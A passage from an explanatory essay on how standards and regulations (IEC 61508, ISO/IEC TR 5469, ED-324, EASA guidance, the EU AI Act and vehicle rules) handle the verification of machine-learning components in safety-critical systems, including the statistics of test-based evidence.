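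IEC 61508 does not require this testing for software. Engineers calculate how often the hardware will fail and compare the result with the SIL, but they control software mainly through how it is developed. The standard's tables grade each development technique as highly recommended, recommended, neutral or not recommended at each SIL. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the next edition's software part, keeps this structure and runs from specifying the software's safety requirements through design, coding, testing and modification. A program therefore qualifies for SIL 3 because its developers followed the methods for that level, without anyone having to measure its failure rate.

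The standard also allows for enclosure and for statistics. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (2009), a reprint of the first edition's catalogue of techniques, describes a "safety bag". This is a monitor on a separate computer, built to a different specification, that keeps the main computer's actions safe even if they are incorrect. It resembles the run-time monitor in a Simplex system.

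The same catalogue lets developers rely on a software module's record in use. The module needs 300 operational runs to show a failure rate below 1 in 100 per demand with 95% confidence, and 690,000 to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 with 99.9% confidence. These numbers match the formula for failure-free tests, after rounding. The module also needs an unchanged specification, at least a year of service, a known profile of demands and no safety-related failures. A pedestrian detector known to miss people would fail the last condition, however low its miss rate. The catalogue says that such a record will rarely be enough on its own.

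### What "not recommended" covers

*Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, gives the usual reading of IEC 61508, under which AI is not recommended above SIL 1 and the standard is neutral at SIL 1. Engineers often go further and cite the standard as advising against AI altogether.

The entry in the software tables is narrower than that. Its full name is "artificial intelligence fault correction", which the catalogue of techniques describes as an AI program that would watch a running system, forecast faults from trends, and correct them or limit their effects. The description mentions rules derived directly from the specifications, and its references are a 1986 conference paper and a 1989 textbook on expert systems. A note also points to a warning elsewhere in the catalogue that a safety system should normally discard faulty data instead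 of trying to correct it.

The entry does not cover a neural network that detects pedestrians, because such a network does not correct faults in another program. Even for fault correction, developers can use a technique that is "not recommended", but under the 2010 edition they should explain why and agree the reasons with the assessor.

IEC 61508 therefore neither forbids learned components in general nor explains how to approve them. André Steimers and Thomas Bömer, of the German accident insurers' research institute, write in KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* that the standard contains "no usable information" on AI in this context. The rest of the standard is the practical obstacle, because it calls for a specification that a detector's developers cannot write. This often comes close to excluding learned components, as Parnas wants, although the committee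 never adopted his argument.

### TR 5469 and the requirements that should follow it

ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, addressed the gap in January 2024 with a technical report, TR 5469. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that learned functions are driven less by specifications than by data, so the usual measures against design errors need additions. The full text, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces, classifies each use of AI by its influence on safety:

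| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make automated decisions |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, for example for diagnosis, but makes no automated decisions |
| B1, B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system, with or without automated decisions in the function they develop |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often it has to act |
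| D | Outside the safety function and separated well enough to have no effect on it |

It then sorts the technology into three classes. Developers can build and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology doesn't fully fit those standards, but additional methods can compensate. For Class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. The software libraries that carry out a network's arithmetic can belong to Class I, while the deep-learning model is more likely to be Class II or III.

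A detector that triggers a car's emergency brake would be at level A1. If its makers could define its operating domain, test it on representative data and justify the remaining errors, they might argue for Class II. A network that steers a delivery robot could be at level D if conventional software prevented every dangerous movement. At level D, the report lets developers use existing standards whatever the network's class. It also lets the network keep learning in use, which it doesn't allow at levels A to C.

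Under TR 5469, developers of a learned component choose the properties they need at each stage, from collecting data to producing outputs, then find methods for achieving them and derive acceptance criteria. The criteria must fit an overall principle of acceptable risk, such as ALARP, and the whole argument may take the form of an assurance case. This approach combines enclosure with tolerances, but TR 5469 gives no failure rate and leaves the choice of numbers to the developer.

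Steimers and Bömer, who saw the report before its publication, found the scheme partly circular. It classifies a technology by whether safety standards can handle it, but the report was written because those standards did not address AI. They also objected that the usage levels ignore how much harm the whole system could do. A network that stops a conveyor belt could therefore have the same level as one that shuts down a chemical reactor.

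A technical report provides information but sets no requirements. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) describes how such a report could gain legal weight. It would be followed by a technical specification with requirements, then a European standard, and finally a reference to that standard in the EU's Official Journal. The standard would then be "harmonised", meaning manufacturers could use it to demonstrate compliance with the law it supports.

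The specification is ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will set requirements for AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around AI, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. Part 3 will contain examples. Its project page, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, lists April 10, 2026 as the closing date for a vote on the draft. In June, the page listed no later stage.

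The work has been slow. The safety consultancy exida describes the path in a conference abstract as "longer than initially anticipated" and asks whether the proposed methods are adequate or whether crucial ones are still undiscovered. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025), Michael Kindermann, a participant in the work who heads functional safety at a sensor manufacturer, complains of people who feed data into a system "and cheer if it showed nice behaviour". He wants AI developers to adopt the discipline of safety engineers, including control of requirements and versions and solid evidence that the concept works. He also expects that manufacturers, who now have to defend using AI, may one day have to defend not using it when it would have prevented an accident.

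IEC (2026) lists the third edition of IEC 61508 as still in development, with the final vote on Part 1 closing on November 13, 2026. The new scope includes a clarification on AI, but IEC describes the related requirements as limited to hazard and risk analysis, with references to outside guidance. The edition will therefore not settle by itself how to verify AI components. IEC's summary of Part 3 mentions new guidance on "data driven systems", which could be mistaken for machine learning. In the 2010 edition, the phrase referred to conventional software that engineers configure with tables of data. The third edition will also absorb an earlier specification on reusing existing software and, as IEC notes for Part 7, revise the guidance on components proven in use.

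### Why tracing fails in aviation

Aviation authorities assign each function a development assurance level from A to E, according to the worst effect its failure could have. Failures at level A could destroy the aircraft. Under the software guideline DO-178C, engineers break each requirement for such a function into smaller ones, write code for each, and trace every piece of code back to the requirement it serves. If a piece of code serves no requirement, somebody either left out a requirement or added something the aircraft does not need.

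Tracing a neural network this way reveals almost nothing. A network that looks for No Entry signs would have the same code as one that looks for dogs. Only the constants would differ, and no requirement corresponds to any one of them. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to the US Federal Aviation Administration, states that the main gap in current certification is that a machine produces the detailed design, and nobody can trace it directly to what the function needs.

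SAE International and EUROCAE, which write standards for the American and European aviation industries, formed a joint committee to fill the gap. Their draft, ARP6983/ED-324, applies to a "machine learning constituent", meaning one or more models and the data processing they need. Engineers set requirements for the constituent's performance and data at the aircraft system level, then control how the team collects data, trains the model and installs it. The committee summarizes the case for tolerances by describing safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance".

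The same presentation describes an installed model as ordinary software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. The two statements are compatible if "correct" means that the installed program computes what the trained model computed. Engineers can check exactly whether it does, and judge the model's errors against a threshold.

The first issue of the SAE International and EUROCAE standard will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. Developers may not use it for functions above level C, the level at which the worst failure is "major", such as one that greatly increases the pilots' workload. The two organisations justify this restriction as caution about a new technology, but it also fits what testing can achieve. Authorities expect major failures to occur less than once in 100,000 flight hours, and confirming that rate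 would take 300,000 hours without a failure. Testing cannot confirm the level A limit of one failure in a billion hours.

ED-324 has not been published. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed it as a draft, with a new target of December 31, 2026. Separate reports on human factors and information security, which the first issue leaves out, have the same target date. A study of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, is due in mid-2027.

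### EASA's proposals on data and generalisation

Even after publication, ED-324 would not be law, and an aviation authority would still have to accept it as a way for applicants to show that they comply with the rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed its own proposals under the name "learning assurance". Its 2024 concept paper, which is guidance and not legally binding, sets objectives for applicants. A formal proposal on trustworthy AI followed in November 2025.

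Three of its demands replace much of what tracing used to provide:

- The applicant defines the operating domain, including the range of each relevant condition and, where possible, how often each value occurs.
- The data must be accurate, cover that domain and represent it fairly. The developers must keep test data separate from training data.
- The applicant must give a numerical bound on generalisation, meaning how much worse the model may perform on new inputs than on the data already seen, and check it with the test data.

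A simple bound of this kind comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If a model's error rate on n independent test examples is e, then with confidence 1 − δ its true error rate is at most

> e + √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n)

A network that misclassifies 1% of 10,000 test pictures has a true error rate of at most 2.2%, with 95% confidence. An exact calculation lowers that limit to about 1.2%. Bounds based on the training data are much harder to use because they must account for the network's ability to memorise examples. For large networks, they are often so loose that they don't rule out an error rate of 100%.

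The bound holds only if the test pictures come from the same distribution as those in service, so EASA's requirements for the domain and the data matter as much as the formula. Engineers also have less experience with such evidence than with traced code. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* announced the results of a two-year research project on concrete ways to meet the learning-assurance objectives. In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence.

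### Article 9(8) of the AI Act

Article 9(8) of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires providers to test a high-risk AI system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose before they sell it or put it into service. High-risk systems include safety components of the electricity, gas and water supply, as well as systems that help select job applicants or decide who receives public benefits.

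The words "prior defined" prevent a provider from measuring first and then choosing a threshold the system already meets. The word "probabilistic" allows for the system sometimes being wrong. But the article sets no numerical threshold, confidence level or minimum sample. Suppose a provider promises that its system will miss at most 1 in 100 dangerous rises in gas pressure, and tests it on 50 of them. A system that misses 2%, twice the promised rate, would have a 36% chance of catching all 50. Its provider could then claim to have tested it against a probabilistic threshold, although the result would be weak evidence that the system meets that threshold.

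Article 15 also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including those in energy, employment and benefits, the provider checks this claim itself, in a conformity assessment that involves no outside body. Authorities can demand the documents later, and fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (for a large company, whichever is higher).

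None of these duties apply yet. Those for the listed uses were due to start in August 2026, and those for AI in products that already have their own safety laws in August 2027. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has moved the first date to December 2, 2027 and the second to August 2, 2028.

Article 9(8) also leaves out two of the cases where engineers have worked hardest on thresholds. The first is cars and aircraft, which fall under their own EU laws. The Act only requires the Commission to take its high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The second is general-purpose language models, whose developers have separate duties. For the most capable models, these duties include evaluation and adversarial testing, but no probabilistic thresholds. A company that builds a general-purpose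 model into a high-risk system would have to set thresholds for that system.

### A number for automated driving

EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets the conditions under which national authorities may approve a fully automated vehicle for sale. It requires the manufacturer to define acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, taking into account accident data and the performance of competent, careful drivers. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion, based on accidents involving cars, buses and lorries in the EU. The manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport.

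This figure is not binding, although the regulation is. The figure is fairly strict. The American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used corresponds to about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 25 miles per hour, nearly three times the EU's figure. The comparison is rough because it combines different countries and all kinds of road.

A manufacturer would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death to confirm a rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour with 95% confidence. At 25 miles per hour, that is 750 million miles, almost three times the distance Waymo had reported by June 2026. No company can drive that far before its first sale, so approval has to rest on other evidence. The authority reviews the safety concept, audits the manufacturer's safety management, runs tests on tracks and roads, and checks whether the manufacturer's simulations are credible. After approval, the manufacturer must report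 on safety in use. In effect, the manufacturer has to argue that its vehicles will meet a target that can be tested directly only through years of service.

United Nations rules show that a regulator can also write a logical specification for a car with learned components. Countries that apply UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, can approve cars that keep their lane on motorways without a driver's constant attention. If a slower vehicle cuts in ahead and its movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the regulation requires the car to avoid a collision whenever

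> time to collision > v ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the difference between the two speeds. With a difference of 10 metres per second, the car must avoid every collision for which it has more than 1.18 seconds. The formula allows 0.35 seconds to react and then assumes braking at 6 m/s².

The requirement can be exact because it concerns positions and speeds, not pictures. But inspectors can stage only a sample of cut-ins, so passing their tests does not prove that the car always meets the requirement.

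Such formulas suit a motorway better than a city, where far more can happen. The newest UN text, a draft regulation on automated driving systems in general, relies more on the manufacturer's argument. A UN working party approved it in January 2026 and sent it to its parent body for a vote planned for June. The draft requires an audited safety management system, a safety case, tests and monitoring in use. Its standard is a competent and careful human driver, though somebody still has to decide how well such a driver would perform.

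### Who chooses the number and who checks it

The rules divide these tasks differently:

| Rule | Main approach | Who chooses the number | Who checks the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Logical specification and controlled development | The standard sets the bands, and the company's risk analysis selects one | An assessor, who must be more independent where the risk is greater |
| ED-324 (draft) | Tolerances and controlled learning | The system's designers, within aviation's limits for each kind of failure | The aviation authority, if it accepts the document |
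| AI Act, Article 9(8) | Tolerances and testing | The provider | Usually the provider, with authorities able to intervene later |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Safety argument with a statistical target | The manufacturer, with 10⁻⁷ as a suggestion | The approval authority |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Logical specification of the car's behaviour | The regulation | The approval authority |

A company that both chooses a threshold and checks it has a reason to choose one it can easily meet. Medical regulators limit this problem when they review a trial's thresholds before authorising a product, as the FDA did for IDx-DR. Under the AI Act, harmonised standards could also limit it by fixing metrics and minimum samples for each use, but a standard for all high-risk systems can hardly set one acceptable error rate for both systems that control gas valves and systems that screen job applications.

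Some outside checks examine how a team works without measuring how often its product fails. For software at SIL 3, the assessor confirms that the team followed the prescribed methods. For a driverless car, the authority audits how the manufacturer manages safety. This evidence is still useful, since a team that loses track of its versions cannot know which one it tested.

Process evidence is especially hard to interpret for learned components. The service record of airliners gives some idea of what DO-178 achieves for conventional software, but ED-324 has no comparable record because it is still a draft. Until it has one, following its process will show only that a team was careful, and the claim that a component is good enough will have to rest on its measured error rate.
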